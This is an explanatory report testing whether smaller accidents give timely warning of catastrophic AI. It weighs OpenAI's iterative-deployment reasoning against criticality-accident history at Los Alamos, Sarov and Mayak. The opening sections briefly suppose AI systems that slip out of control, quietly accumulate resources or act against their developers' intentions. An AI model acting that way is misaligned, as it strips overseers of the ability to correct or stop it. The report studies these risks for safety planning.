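# Whether early accidents give reliable warning of catastrophic AI

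## The assumption and how it can be tested

AI companies train a model, test it, release it or hold it back, and then train a more capable one. This practice is called staged scaling. Many researchers and several of the companies think a later model could cause a catastrophe, either because people use it to do great harm or because it acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer stop it. Staged scaling rests on the hope that problems will appear early, in systems too weak to do irreparable damage, and that people will fix them before training the next model.

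The hope that early accidents will warn us of catastrophic AI assumes that early failures will be small enough to survive and clear enough for people to heed. Nothing guarantees this for technology in general, but we can check it against history. Nuclear accidents go back to the 1940s, and power reactors and microbiology laboratories have had both small and large accidents. In those fields, we can see whether the small accidents came first and what people did about them. AI's accident record is much shorter, and most of what matters in it dates from 2025 and 2026.

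A leading statement of the assumption comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases successive AI systems so that society and developers can learn from each before the next. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, gives the current wording in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), where he writes that "society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability" and that this takes time. He expects mistakes, and says that the company "will learn quickly and course-correct". He also says that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that the company may at times have to solve serious problems with governments and other developers before going further.

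OpenAI explains the reasoning in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company once expected artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work), to arrive in a single jump. In that case, people could only practice beforehand by treating weak systems with more caution than they needed, as OpenAI did when it at first declined to release GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, in which case the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

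The policy depends on the steps being gradual. If one step is much larger than the steps before it, what people learned earlier may not apply. OpenAI acknowledges that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Altman expects the behaviour of AI systems to become harder to predict as the technology advances. He gives this as a reason for deploying in steps, but it also raises doubts about how much people can learn from one step about the next. Neither document states outright that early failures will be small, but the policy makes little sense unless they are, because a large enough failure would leave nobody able to correct course.

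In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI put somewhat more emphasis on making the case for safety before each step in development, and less on learning after a release. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any of the most advanced training runs of a certain kind continues. Two months later OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. But much of the evidence for such safeguards can only come from systems that already exist, so this approach still relies on the assumption.

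Not everyone shares this assumption. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which presents a game-theoretic model of the race to AGI, concludes that a limited disaster would not by itself change the race. In the model, catastrophe harms leader and follower alike, so that harm doesn't affect whether leading is better than following. The explainer *What is a "warning shot"?* leaves open whether governments would respond effectively to a warning, and whether one would come before an existential disaster, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

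### What counts as a warning shot

Writers on AI risk call an early, instructive failure a "warning shot", but they disagree on what the term covers. *What is a "warning shot"?* records a broad usage that includes anything caused by AI that inspires concern. A narrower usage requires serious harm. EA Forum's *Warning shot*, a topic page on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the term as a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of something worse by making people worry about it. The page uses "warning sign" for any event that raises concern, which could include the publication of an exceptionally persuasive book. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes a third notion, the "fire alarm", as an event that creates common knowledge, so that everybody knows it is time to act and knows that others know it too. AI Impacts adds that people use all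 these terms inconsistently.

Much of the argument depends on which of the two senses of "warning" is used. AI has already produced many warnings in the broad sense, so the prediction that one will precede any catastrophe is almost certain to come true. It has produced none in the EA Forum's narrow sense, and waiting for one would mean waiting until a great many people had died.

Another difficulty is that some definitions of "warning shot" include the response to the accident. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, defined a warning shot by its effect on "a substantial fraction of the relevant human actors", such as governments and AI researchers. The EA Forum's definition likewise requires that the catastrophe increase concern. Such definitions are convenient for planning a political campaign, but they exclude any accident that everyone ignored,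 so the claim that warning shots change minds is true whatever happens.

Testing the assumption requires separating an event from the response to it. In this report, a warning shot is a harmful or nearly harmful event, short of catastrophe, that shows a larger danger is real, whether or not anyone draws that conclusion. A precursor is an earlier event that shared a cause or failure with a later, worse one. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a last safeguard. One event can fit more than one of these definitions. If a crane drops its load on an empty pavement, that is a near miss. If the same worn cable later drops a load on a crowd, the earlier fall was also a precursor, although nobody could have confidently identified it as one at the time. Lead time is the time between the first recognisable warning and the worse event.

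Any description of such an event in AI is partly guesswork. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, suggests candidates including a small disaster, an AI system that slowly accumulates resources, and a system that tries and fails to do something its developers did not want. It also calls for historical case studies of comparable events and the reactions to them, to find out what leads to effective change.

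### The five tests

An early accident protects others from a later catastrophe only if the answer to each of five questions is yes:

1. Did a smaller accident come first?
2. Was it survivable?
3. Did people recognise it as a warning?
4. Did they act on it in time?
5. Did the lesson reach others who ran the same risk?

Meeting all five requirements is harder than meeting any one of them. If each has an 80% chance of being met, independently of the others, the chance that all five are met is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In practice the requirements are somewhat correlated. For example, an accident spectacular enough for people to recognise is also one that others will hear about. The true chance could therefore be a good deal higher than 33%, though no higher than the chance of meeting the least likely requirement.

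The assumption that early accidents give warning depends on several conditions, and any one of them can fail even if the others hold. The catastrophe may be the first event of its kind, leaving no earlier accident to learn from. Or a smaller accident may come first but destroy the means of learning from it, depending on who or what survives. An accident that kills a laboratory worker can leave the laboratory fully able to investigate, whereas one that kills a plant's night shift and destroys the plant and its logs leaves investigators much less to work with. If an AI system slipped out of control, the question would be whether society could still respond.

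Failure to recognise an accident as a warning is harder to notice. People easily find reasons to treat an accident as a special case, such as a careless operator, a faulty gauge, or a mistake that nobody will repeat. An inquiry may describe the sequence of events correctly and still miss that the same sequence could happen on a larger scale. When an accident is kept secret, nobody outside the organisation can recognise it as a warning.

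Even a warning that everyone understands may come too late for a remedy to be put in place before a worse accident. If a committee needs three years to agree on the right rule and the worse accident comes after two, the rule cannot prevent it. An organisation's acknowledgement of a danger also does not show whether its remedy was adequate. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named the company's incident with Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as one of two developments that had underscored the growing risk. This public acknowledgement does not establish whether the company acted in time.

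After an accident, a plant can fix its own equipment completely while another plant, in a different country or a rival firm, keeps using the old design. The accident has then protected only the first plant's workers. That still has some value when the hazard is local, but it may have very little when the hazard could reach everybody, because one operator that hasn't learned from the accident is enough to cause a catastrophe.

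### Counting forwards and counting backwards

How often smaller accidents come before disasters can be measured in two ways, and the results can be very far apart. Suppose that an industry has 1,000 accidents and 10 disasters on record, and that 9 of the disasters each followed a different accident with the same cause. Then 9 of the 10 disasters (90%) were preceded by such an accident, but only 9 of the 1,000 accidents (0.9%) were followed by such a disaster.

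Both figures are correct. The backward count bears on whether some warning is likely to come before a catastrophe, which defenders of staged scaling need to know. The forward count bears on how a manager should treat a single accident report, and it explains much of the inaction that later looks reckless. A manager who dismisses every accident will be right 991 times in 1,000, but dismissing them all may still be unwise. If a thorough response to an accident always prevents the disaster that would have followed, responding to all 1,000 prevents 9 disasters. That is worthwhile if a disaster costs more than about 111 times as much as a response. The ratio is surely far higher for a catastrophe, but the manager sees the cost of every response and almost never sees a disaster.

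Both figures depend on what counts as an accident. If every tripped alarm and misread dial counts, nearly every disaster has a precursor, and the share of accidents that lead to disaster falls towards zero. A high backward figure therefore means little unless one also knows how many accidents there were in total.

A high share of disasters can be preceded by accidents even when those accidents carry no information about where disaster will strike. Suppose an industry has 100 plants, 90 of which have had small accidents, and investigators count any earlier accident at the same plant as a precursor. Nine disasters occur at those 90 plants, and one occurs at the 10 plants with clean records. Although 90% of the disasters had a "precursor", the disaster rate is 10% in both groups, so an inspector who concentrated on the plants with accidents would have done no better than one who chose plants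 at random. A precursor therefore has to share a cause or failure with the later event, and it helps to know how often the same failure occurred where no disaster followed.

Hindsight makes it hard to find out whether a disaster gave clear warning. Investigators go through years of logs and memoranda already knowing what happened, and from hundreds of irregularities they pick out the few that fit. No one searches as hard at a plant where nothing happened, though its files might hold just as many ominous memoranda. Counts made by looking back from disasters therefore tend to be too high, and warnings look clearer in the final report than they did at the time. Lead times also tend to be overstated, since an investigator who can choose the starting point can usually find an earlier one. The best protection is to rely on what people wrote before the disaster. An engineer's letter predicting the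 failure is much stronger evidence that someone recognised a warning than a remark in an inquiry report that staff should have seen it coming.

Survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions only from the cases that remain to be examined, has two opposite effects. One is to make warnings look less useful than they are, because when people heed a warning and fix the fault, the disaster never happens and no one can count it. For example, if 50 disasters were developing and 49 gave a warning, people might heed 40 of the warnings and prevent those disasters. The other 10 would occur, 9 after an ignored warning and 1 without warning. People would have heeded 82% of the warnings (40 of 49), but a historian who studied only the 10 disasters would find that they heeded none. The 40 successes would be among the accidents that led to nothing, where they would look exactly like accidents that could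 never have led to a disaster.

Civilisation's survival of every accident so far is weaker evidence than it seems that future accidents will be survivable, because nobody would be left to record one that was beyond recovery. For nuclear and laboratory accidents this is mostly a theoretical worry, since physics and epidemiology give independent grounds for thinking that a small accident stays small. There is no comparably settled theory of how large an AI accident can be.

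### The choice of cases

The cases were chosen for their documentation rather than at random. The five tests require knowing what people knew before the worse event, when they knew it and what they did next, and for most accidents in most industries no such record exists. Nuclear accidents left physical measurements and inquiry reports, and microbiologists have surveyed infections among their colleagues for decades. The influenza outbreak of 1977 and the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 partly offset the bias toward well-documented cases, since they are of interest because of secrecy and disputed evidence. For the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026, outsiders depend heavily on the developers' own accounts.

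A selection like this favours accidents bad enough to prompt an inquiry, countries that publish the results, and technologies that stayed in use after their accidents. Its percentages therefore do not apply to dangerous technologies in general, and even less to ones nobody has built yet. The cases are still useful in other ways. One disaster without a precursor is enough to refute the claim that disasters always have precursors, and a well-recorded failure to heed a warning can show, step by step, how such failures happen.

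*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear domain for lessons about governing AI. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses across the whole economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that much of the comparison's value does not depend on close similarity. It supplies concepts and cautionary lessons, including the lesson that a remedy that worked for nuclear technology would fail for AI. This seems right, but it gives less support for applying nuclear frequencies to AI, because a rate carries over from one field to another only if its causes do too.

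### Laboratory infections and chain reactions

A laboratory-acquired infection is one that a person catches through work in a laboratory, for instance from a needle, a splash, or airborne droplets too small to see. A laboratory escape is the accidental release of a pathogen from a laboratory into the community or the environment. A technician who falls ill but infects nobody outside the laboratory has had a laboratory-acquired infection without an escape. If she passes the disease to someone on the bus home, the pathogen has escaped. A pathogen can also escape through a faulty filter or a contaminated drain without infecting any staff.

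How far an escaped disease spreads depends largely on whether it passes from person to person, as influenza readily does and anthrax rarely does. Escapes are hard to recognize because symptoms may take days to appear, and a microbiologist with a fever may have caught it from her children. Mild infections may never be counted.

A criticality accident, an unintended nuclear chain reaction in uranium or plutonium, is far harder to miss. It releases a burst of radiation that instruments register at once, and people in the room have often seen a blue flash. Neutrons, which are particles from the nuclei of atoms, sustain the reaction. When a neutron strikes an atom of certain kinds of uranium or plutonium, the atom can split and release energy along with two or three more neutrons on average. Some of these split other atoms, and the rest escape through the surface of the material or are absorbed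 by atoms that do not split.

Physicists write *k* for the average number of neutrons from each split that go on to cause another. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, sustains itself if *k* is exactly 1, when the material is called critical, and grows if *k* is above 1. Even a small excess over 1 can produce rapid growth, because the generations follow one another so quickly. In the simplest model, a *k* of 1.01 multiplies the reaction about 21,000 times over a thousand generations, which can pass in well under a second. The process can be controlled because a small share of the neutrons, under 1%, emerges with a delay of up to a minute or so. Reactor operators keep *k* so close to 1 that the reaction cannot grow without these late neutrons, which gives the operators and their machinery time to react. If *k* rises far enough that the reaction grows without the late neutrons, it grows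 too fast for any operator to react.

A power reactor runs on a controlled chain reaction. After the reaction stops, the fragments of split atoms keep giving off heat, and without cooling the fuel can melt. In a process plant, a factory that dissolves, purifies or shapes nuclear material, nobody intends a chain reaction, and there may be little shielding between the workers and the vessels. If a reaction starts, its heat usually stops it by making the material expand or the solution bubble, which lets more neutrons escape and brings *k* below 1. The reaction may start again as the material settles. Physicists call the burst of power an excursion and measure it by the number of atoms split. It can kill people a few metres away and leave the building standing, which is one physical reason why people further away have survived accidents of this type.

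The critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, and it varies with the material's shape and surroundings. A larger piece has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes. For the same reason, a compact lump loses fewer neutrons than a thin sheet or a narrow column of the same weight. Surroundings matter because many ordinary materials, including water and the human body, reflect some of the escaping neutrons back. An amount that is harmless in one vessel can therefore be critical in another. If a piece is already close to critical, a person working beside it can make it critical by moving one object a short way with one hand.

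## Los Alamos, 1945 and 1946: two deaths with the same plutonium core

Two physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, died after accidents with the same plutonium sphere, a bomb core weighing 6.2 kilograms. Harry Daghlian dropped a brick on 21 August 1945, and Louis Slotin let a screwdriver slip on 21 May 1946. Both were doing critical experiments, in which physicists bring nuclear material close to critical and count neutrons to see how close it has come.

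Neither accident was the laboratory's first. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), a joint American and Russian catalogue, lists two earlier bursts at Los Alamos. One, on 11 February 1945, came from a machine nicknamed the Dragon, which dropped a slug of uranium compound through a hole in a stack of the same material, letting the reaction grow for about a hundredth of a second. The team had been making these bursts steadily larger, and the last one heated the blocks of uranium compound until they blistered and swelled. The catalogue records no exposures. *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) puts the participants' exposures below 25 rep, a unit then in use, which was a small dose. They had stood behind a concrete-block wall and released the slug with a cord.

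The accident of 6 June 1945 came closer to hurting someone. Experimenters packed 35.4 kilograms of enriched uranium into a plastic box, stood it in a tank and let in water to slow and reflect the neutrons. The box leaked, and the uranium became critical before the water had covered it. The setup had no quick way to stop the reaction, and the drain valve was 15 feet from the inlet. The reaction ran for five or ten seconds. Two people received 66 rep each and a third received 7.4, all well below a lethal dose. The laboratory was using the uranium again three days later.

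APS News' *May 21, 1946* (2014) recounts a near miss from the same summer, which the physicist Robert Wilson later recalled. A member of the critical assemblies group was stacking uranium cubes on a wooden table, with only one neutron counter, when Wilson noticed that the counter wasn't working. When it came back on, it lit up at once, and Wilson believed that a few more cubes could have been lethal. He complained furiously to Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, but had to leave the next day for the first bomb test and did not pursue the matter.

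Daghlian was working alone, building a wall of tungsten carbide bricks around the core to reflect neutrons into it. As he moved the last brick over the top, he saw from the counters that it would take the assembly past critical. He pulled his hand back, and the brick fell onto the middle of the stack. He pushed it off and took the stack apart, but he received a radiation dose of about 510 rem. A whole-body dose of roughly 400 rem kills about half of untreated people. Daghlian died about four weeks later. An army guard in the building, who had no part in the experiment, received about 50 rem.

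The laboratory investigated the accident, and on 2 October 1945 its staff deliberately ran a similar assembly to work out what dose Daghlian had received. But Malenfant records only one new procedure after Daghlian's death, a ban on doing hazardous experiments alone. The ban would have given Daghlian a witness and perhaps someone to object, but it would not have prevented him from dropping the brick, and it would have put a second person beside the core.

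### The second death

Raemer Schreiber, a physicist who was in the room when Slotin had his accident, described it a week later in a memorandum that Malenfant reprints. Slotin was about to leave for the bomb tests at Bikini Atoll. Alvin Graves, who planned to do experiments while Slotin was away, asked him to demonstrate a critical assembly. Slotin first said that he lacked the materials. Then he remembered that cores for the tests were in the building, and offered to do one "in about two minutes". Schreiber replied that he would leave if Slotin did it that quickly, but would stay if he took half an hour. Schreiber wrote that he did not mean this seriously, since they all trusted Slotin's judgment.

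Slotin set the core in the lower half of a beryllium shell and began to lower the upper half over it. One edge of the upper half touched the bottom half, and the opposite edge rested on the tip of a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. Schreiber saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat. Slotin flipped the upper half off, probably within half a second. He received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later.

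Seven other people were in the room, most of them there for other work, and they received between 37 and 360 rem. One was the guard, Patrick Cleary, whose job was to keep the plutonium in sight. *The blue flash* (Wellerstein, 2016) quotes an archived statement in which Cleary said that he "did not actually know what the material or sphere was".

Witnesses disagreed about what happened to the one safeguard against the shell dropping. Schreiber wrote that Slotin had put in wedges to hold the shell up, and that they failed. In Cleary's version, which the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident* relays from a later narrative, Slotin was using the screwdriver to remove the spacers. In either case, the laboratory could not have relied on the safeguard.

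### Who had warned Slotin's group

In the best-known version of the story, Enrico Fermi told Slotin that he would be "dead within a year" if he kept working that way. APS News repeats the remark without giving a source. The same article says the core exploded at Bikini, but Wellerstein found that the laboratory melted it down and reused the plutonium. Fermi may have made the remark, but the story is weak evidence. Wilson's account is better evidence because he was there, but he gave it after both deaths, and he had complained to Oppenheimer rather than to Slotin.

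The papers from 1946 contain no protest. Schreiber wrote that the observers, "by their silence, agreed to the procedure", and that the procedure had nominally complied with the existing rules. He thought that nearly everyone present knew enough to have objected, and that they should all share any responsibility. Two weeks after the accident the physicist Philip Morrison, in a letter that the Los Alamos Historical Society reproduces, called Slotin's test the "usual hasty and not-much planned experiment". The word "usual" suggests that Slotin's colleagues knew how he and others worked and had got used to it.

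Still, the laboratory understood the danger. The Dragon's operators had worked from behind concrete, and Daghlian had died in 1945. According to *A History of Critical Experiments at Pajarito Site* (Paxton, 1983), the laboratory chose an isolated canyon for these experiments in 1946, while people were still doing them by hand, so that others would be protected if an accident happened. The isolation did not protect the experimenters, who were the people most likely to have one. By the tests set out earlier, smaller accidents had come first, the laboratory had survived them and its staff had recognised the hazard. The laboratory failed to act on what it knew, although nine months was ample time to stop the experiments, which it did within days of the second accident.

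### A quarter of a mile

Darol Froman, the laboratory's deputy director, suspended all hand assembly until staff could do the work by remote control. The first remote experiment took place on 13 April 1947, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Lest We Forget*, less than eleven months after Slotin's accident. According to Paxton, who worked at the site for decades, the designers protected the operators with distance rather than thick walls, and built simple machines rather than dexterous robots. They put the machines a quarter of a mile from the control room and relied on gravity, which does not break down, to pull an assembly apart in an emergency.

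Schreiber warned that remote control without a fast way to separate the pieces might turn a burst into a real explosion, because nobody would be there to separate them by hand, as Slotin had in May 1946. He also predicted that new rules would not prevent more accidents, and recommended moving people to other work as soon as they stopped being nervous.

He was right about the rules. McLaughlin and colleagues list seven accidental bursts in remotely operated machines at Los Alamos between 1951 and 1962. In 1952 two people independently miscalculated how many uranium plates they could safely bring together, and nobody had plotted the graph, required by the regulations, that would have exposed the error. In 1962 a crew wrongly assumed that somebody had run an assembly the day before. The worst burst came in 1957, when experimenters moved a large mass of graphite and plastic too close to a bare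 uranium sphere called Lady Godiva. The metal warped and nearly melted at its centre, and the machine was beyond practical repair.

None of these bursts gave anyone a significant dose. The catalogue's figures for four of the Los Alamos accidents show how little the size of a burst had to do with who died:

| Date | Atoms split | Where the most exposed person was | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|
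| 6 June 1945 | 3–4 × 10¹⁶ | near the tank | 66 rep |
| 21 August 1945 | about 10¹⁶ | hands on the assembly | 510 rem (fatal) |
| 21 May 1946 | about 3 × 10¹⁵ | hands on the assembly | 2,100 rem (fatal) |
| 12 February 1957 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | a quarter of a mile away | not significant |

The 1957 burst was about forty times as large as the one that killed Slotin. In his foreword to the catalogue, Hugh Paxton recalls that the operator exclaimed "a disaster!" during the first of the remote accidents. He writes that, with the operators a quarter of a mile from the machine, each of these disasters "proved to be without consequence". He adds that people should still have avoided the errors behind them, and that the laboratory circulated accounts of the accidents to discourage others.

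Distance from the experiments let people at Los Alamos survive their mistakes, though they were still as likely to get the arithmetic wrong or assume that a colleague had done the checking. It also let the laboratory study its errors in detail when the only damage was to metal. By 1983 Paxton could report 35 years of critical assembly work without a death or disabling radiation injury, and according to Linda Hall Library, Daghlian and Slotin are the only people ever killed by criticality experiments at Los Alamos. The protection covered only the experiments, however, and in 1958 a chain reaction in one of the laboratory's processing plants killed a worker standing beside the vessel.

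### Sarov, 17 June 1997

Sarov, about 400 kilometres east of Moscow, is the home of the Soviet Union's first nuclear weapons laboratory. Its physicists had also adopted remote operation, but only for part of the work. They built the two halves of a critical assembly by hand, the lower one on a table that could drop and the upper one on a carriage, and then brought the halves together from behind about three metres of concrete.

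On the morning of 17 June 1997, a 41-year-old technician at Sarov was recreating an assembly from 1972. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Criticality Accident in Sarov* (2001) describes him as skilled, with several hundred criticality experiments behind him. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, he had miscopied the diameter of the copper reflector from the old logbook, writing 265 millimetres instead of 205. He used the largest copper shells he could find, which were 258 millimetres across, so far more copper surrounded the uranium than in 1972 and reflected more neutrons back into it. Then a copper half-shell slipped from his gloved hand and fell onto the lower half of the assembly.

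There was a flash. The safety system dropped the table as designed, but the entire critical assembly was on the table and went down with it. The man walked out, closed the doors and told his colleagues he thought the dose would kill him. He died 66 hours later. The chain reaction went on for six and a half days, until a team lifted most of the assembly away with a suction device hanging from a remotely operated crane.

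Los Alamos introduced a rule against working alone after Daghlian's death. Slotin's group followed it in 1946, but he still had a fatal accident with others present. The man who died at Sarov in 1997 had been working alone, although procedures there required a supervisor in the hall. A supervisor might have caught the wrong number, so the rule had some value, but it only worked if the person whose overconfidence it was meant to check chose to follow it.

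Secrecy does not explain much of this. Los Alamos announced Slotin's accident to the press within days and published the first edition of the catalogue in 1967. By 1994 its criticality specialists were in contact with their counterparts at Sarov. The Soviet laboratories also had their own warnings. At Sarov in 1953, an operator working alone fitted stops of the wrong thickness and melted part of a plutonium core. He was unharmed because he was in another room. In 1963, two men there were adjusting a machine with an assembly still in place when the assembly went critical. They survived doses of about 370 and 550 rem. In 1968, at Chelyabinsk-70, the Soviet Union's second weapons laboratory, two specialists with theatre tickets for that evening hurried through one more experiment, guiding a heavy reflector into place from close by. Both died, and the investigators blamed overconfidence and haste.

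McLaughlin and colleagues describe nine deaths in critical experiments, excluding accidents in working reactors. Two were Daghlian's and Slotin's. The other seven happened in other countries after Los Alamos had moved its people away from the assemblies: one in Yugoslavia in 1958, five in the Soviet Union and Russia, and one in Argentina in 1983. All seven people were in the room with the assembly. Their deaths show that some people were still running the same risk fifty years later without the protection of distance, a remedy that had worked since 1947. The catalogue does not say how many experiments each country ran, so we cannot use these deaths to compare how safe each country's practice was per experiment.

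What outsiders could learn from Sarov also depended on which account they read. Two days after the accident, Kudrik (1997) reported in *Severe accident at nuclear laboratory* that malfunctioning research equipment was to blame. The IAEA's report, which expressly excludes direct causes, mentions the slip of the hand but not the miscopied diameter. Kudrik's account would have led readers to inspect the machinery, while the IAEA's might have led them to look for ways to prevent slips, such as better gloves.

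The IAEA concluded that written rules had not prevented the accident at Sarov and that laboratories needed to consider automating such work wherever practicable. Schreiber had recommended remote control wherever feasible in 1946, and Malenfant had presented the lessons of Los Alamos to an American safety workshop in May 1996, thirteen months before the Sarov accident. But even Malenfant accepted that some assembly by hand is inevitable, because somebody has to put the pieces together before a machine can move them. Safety during that step still depends partly on a person's caution, which tends to decline with experience. The man at Sarov believed he was rebuilding something that had worked before, and after several hundred earlier experiments he had little reason to doubt it.

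## Twenty-two criticality accidents in process plants, 1953 to 1999

Workers in process plants prepare uranium and plutonium for weapons and reactor fuel. Unlike the physicists at Los Alamos and Sarov, they never mean to bring the material close to critical. Few are experts in the physics, and many work within arm's reach of the vessels, so their safety depends on never letting too much material collect in one place. McLaughlin and colleagues describe 22 accidents in which too much collected: 13 in Russia, seven in the United States, one in Britain and one in Japan. Nine workers died, and three survivors lost limbs. The other 38 accidents in the catalogue happened in experiments and research reactors.

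Twenty-one of the 22 accidents involved liquids. The hydrogen in water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are much more likely to split atoms, so a chain reaction needs far less material in solution than in solid metal. The core that killed Daghlian and Slotin weighed 6.2 kilograms and stayed below critical until somebody surrounded it with reflectors. In 1953 about 0.85 kilograms of plutonium, dissolved in 31 litres of acid, became critical in a Soviet storage vessel.

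Liquids also leak, siphon and settle where nobody expects them. In June 1958, workers at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were filling storage pipes with water to check for leaks. They did not know that uranium solution had been seeping into one of the pipes through a valve. The pipes were only five inches across, too narrow for the solution to become critical there. Then the workers drained the pipes into a 55-gallon drum. The uranium solution ran out ahead of the water, and the man watching the drum saw a blue flash. Eight people received between 29 and 461 rem. All survived, and according to the catalogue, the prompt evacuation saved at least one of their lives.

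### Ten quiet years

Plants handled enough material to sustain a chain reaction for about a decade before the first reported accident, in March 1953 at Mayak, which made plutonium for Soviet weapons in the Urals. The next came in 1957. Soviet plants had nine accidents between 1957 and 1965, and American plants had six between 1958 and 1964, or about one a year in each country. In the 34 years from 1966 to 1999, there were only six worldwide. McLaughlin and colleagues put the later rate at about one every ten years, which fits the three Russian accidents of that period, though the United States had just one, in 1978.

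At the end of the quiet decade, a statistician could have used the absence of accidents to estimate an upper limit on their rate. If accidents happen at random, at a steady average rate of *r* a year, the chance of having none in ten years is e^(−10*r*), which falls to 5% when *r* is 0.3. The statistician would therefore have concluded, with 95% confidence, that the rate was no higher than about 0.3 a year, or three accidents in a decade. Within a few years, the rate was about one a year in each of two countries, more than three times that limit.

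If the true rate had been one accident a year all along, the chance of ten years without one would have been about 1 in 22,000, so luck does not explain the difference. The mistake was to assume a steady rate while production was growing very fast. If work had grown tenfold and each unit of it had stayed as risky as before, the ceiling would have risen to three accidents a year, and the later accidents would have been consistent with the accident-free record. The risk may also grow faster than the work. A workshop that holds slightly more than one critical mass can have an accident only if nearly all of its material ends up in one vessel, whereas a plant that holds fifty critical masses can have one by misplacing 2% of its stock.

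The quiet decade did not reflect good practice either. Before the first accident in Russia, nearly all the process vessels there had shapes in which solution could become critical, because those shapes allowed the highest production. The record may also be incomplete. The two operators at Mayak in 1953 had no training in criticality, and their building had no alarm. When the vessel foamed and grew hot, they put the solution back where it had come from, told nobody and finished the shift. An investigation began only because one of them fell ill two days later, so an accident with a smaller dose might have gone unrecorded.

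### Why accidents became rarer

McLaughlin and colleagues think that production grew faster than attention to the hazard in the second decade, and that attention then caught up. Plants replaced wide vessels with ones of "favourable geometry", which were too narrow or too thin for a chain reaction. By 1968 Russian plants had replaced more than 95% of their unsafe vessels. Managers hired specialists whose only job was to prevent criticality. Physicists measured critical masses and published the first collections of data in the late 1950s, and the first national standards followed in the mid-1960s.

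This explanation is plausible, especially the part about vessels, because a narrow pipe is safe even when the worker filling it has made a mistake. But some of the later improvement may have come from less pressure to produce, since most of the accidents happened in the peak years of the Cold War, when governments wanted as much material as possible. The catalogue gives no production figures, and there are too few accidents to tell how much each cause contributed.

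Staff at some plants already knew the remedy before the accident. In late 1958 the criticality committee at Los Alamos reviewed the laboratory's plutonium recovery area, where the staff planned to replace the large tanks with narrow pipes. The pipes would take six to eight months to arrive, and the laboratory agreed to keep relying until then on the written rules and careful handling that had kept the area safe for more than seven years. About a month after the review, on 30 December, a worker switched on the stirrer in a tank one metre across. He did not know that a layer of solvent holding 3.1 kilograms of plutonium was floating on top. The layer was 203 millimetres thick and would have been critical at 210. The stirrer pushed liquid towards the middle, making the layer thick enough there to become critical. The worker, who was looking in through a sight glass, died 36 hours later. The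 laboratory then installed the pipes during a shutdown of about six weeks.

In 1974 analysts at the Idaho Chemical Processing Plant wrote that a chain reaction might follow if one of the plant's chemical feeds became diluted, but they wrongly assumed that the feed would also have to stop. In October 1978 a leaking water valve diluted the feed. The density alarm on one tank did not work, nobody had installed the alarm planned for the next tank, and the recorder that could have revealed the leak had been out of paper for more than two weeks. Heavy shielding protected the staff from the chain reaction that followed.

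In 1996 workers at a fuel plant in Novosibirsk, Siberia, opened a collection vessel and found a 5.5-kilogram deposit, mostly uranium, that had been building up for over ten years. They removed it but did not look for similar deposits in the tanks at the other end of the pipe, because the rules did not require anyone to monitor uranium there. Those tanks became critical in May 1997. They were thin and flat, a supposedly safe shape, but had bulged in places to 32% more than their design thickness. The plant had also switched, without consulting the regulator, to more highly enriched uranium, which contains a larger share of the atoms that split easily. Nobody received a significant dose. The deposit was a precursor by any definition, in the same process and with the same cause, and the plant had about a year after finding it to look further.

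### Seven accidents at Mayak

Mayak had seven of the 13 Russian accidents and five of the nine deaths.

| Date | What went wrong | Criticality alarm in the building | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 1953 | workers filled a vessel that the log wrongly showed as empty | no | one man lost both legs |
| 21 April 1957 | uranium built up in a vessel that staff no longer scrubbed out | no | one death |
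| 2 January 1958 | experimenters lifted a vessel to pour it out by hand | no | three deaths |
| 5 December 1960 | an engineer falsified the log of an overloaded vessel | yes | doses up to about 2 rem |
| 7 September 1962 | workers treated rich residues as ordinary ones | yes | no significant dose |
| 16 December 1965 | a laboratory gave the result for the wrong batch | yes | doses below 0.3 rem |
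| 10 December 1968 | workers poured plutonium solution into an improvised vessel | yes | one death; another man lost both legs and a hand |

After the death in 1957, the managers installed a radiation meter, revised the instructions and improved the operators' training, but they restarted the process within days with essentially the same equipment. They also realised that the critical amounts for the plant's vessels had only been calculated, so they set up an experiment inside the plant to measure them.

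That experiment caused the next accident. On 2 January 1958, the experimenters were supposed to drain a large vessel into six-litre bottles. To save time, three of them unbolted it and lifted it to pour out the rest. The movement changed the shape of the liquid, and their bodies reflected neutrons into it. The solution went critical and hit the ceiling, five metres up. All three died within six days, and a colleague standing 2.5 metres away later went blind. The plant had started the measurements to learn from an earlier death, and it gave them up after this accident.

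Alarms did more good. The three accidents in buildings without an alarm killed four people, while the four in buildings with an alarm killed one. In 1960 an operator left the room to report that a detector was sounding on and off, which may have saved his life, as the full alarm went off shortly afterwards. The numbers are small, and in 1962 the operators may simply have been on a break. Still, Mayak seems to have become better at keeping workers alive in accidents several years before it became better at preventing accidents.

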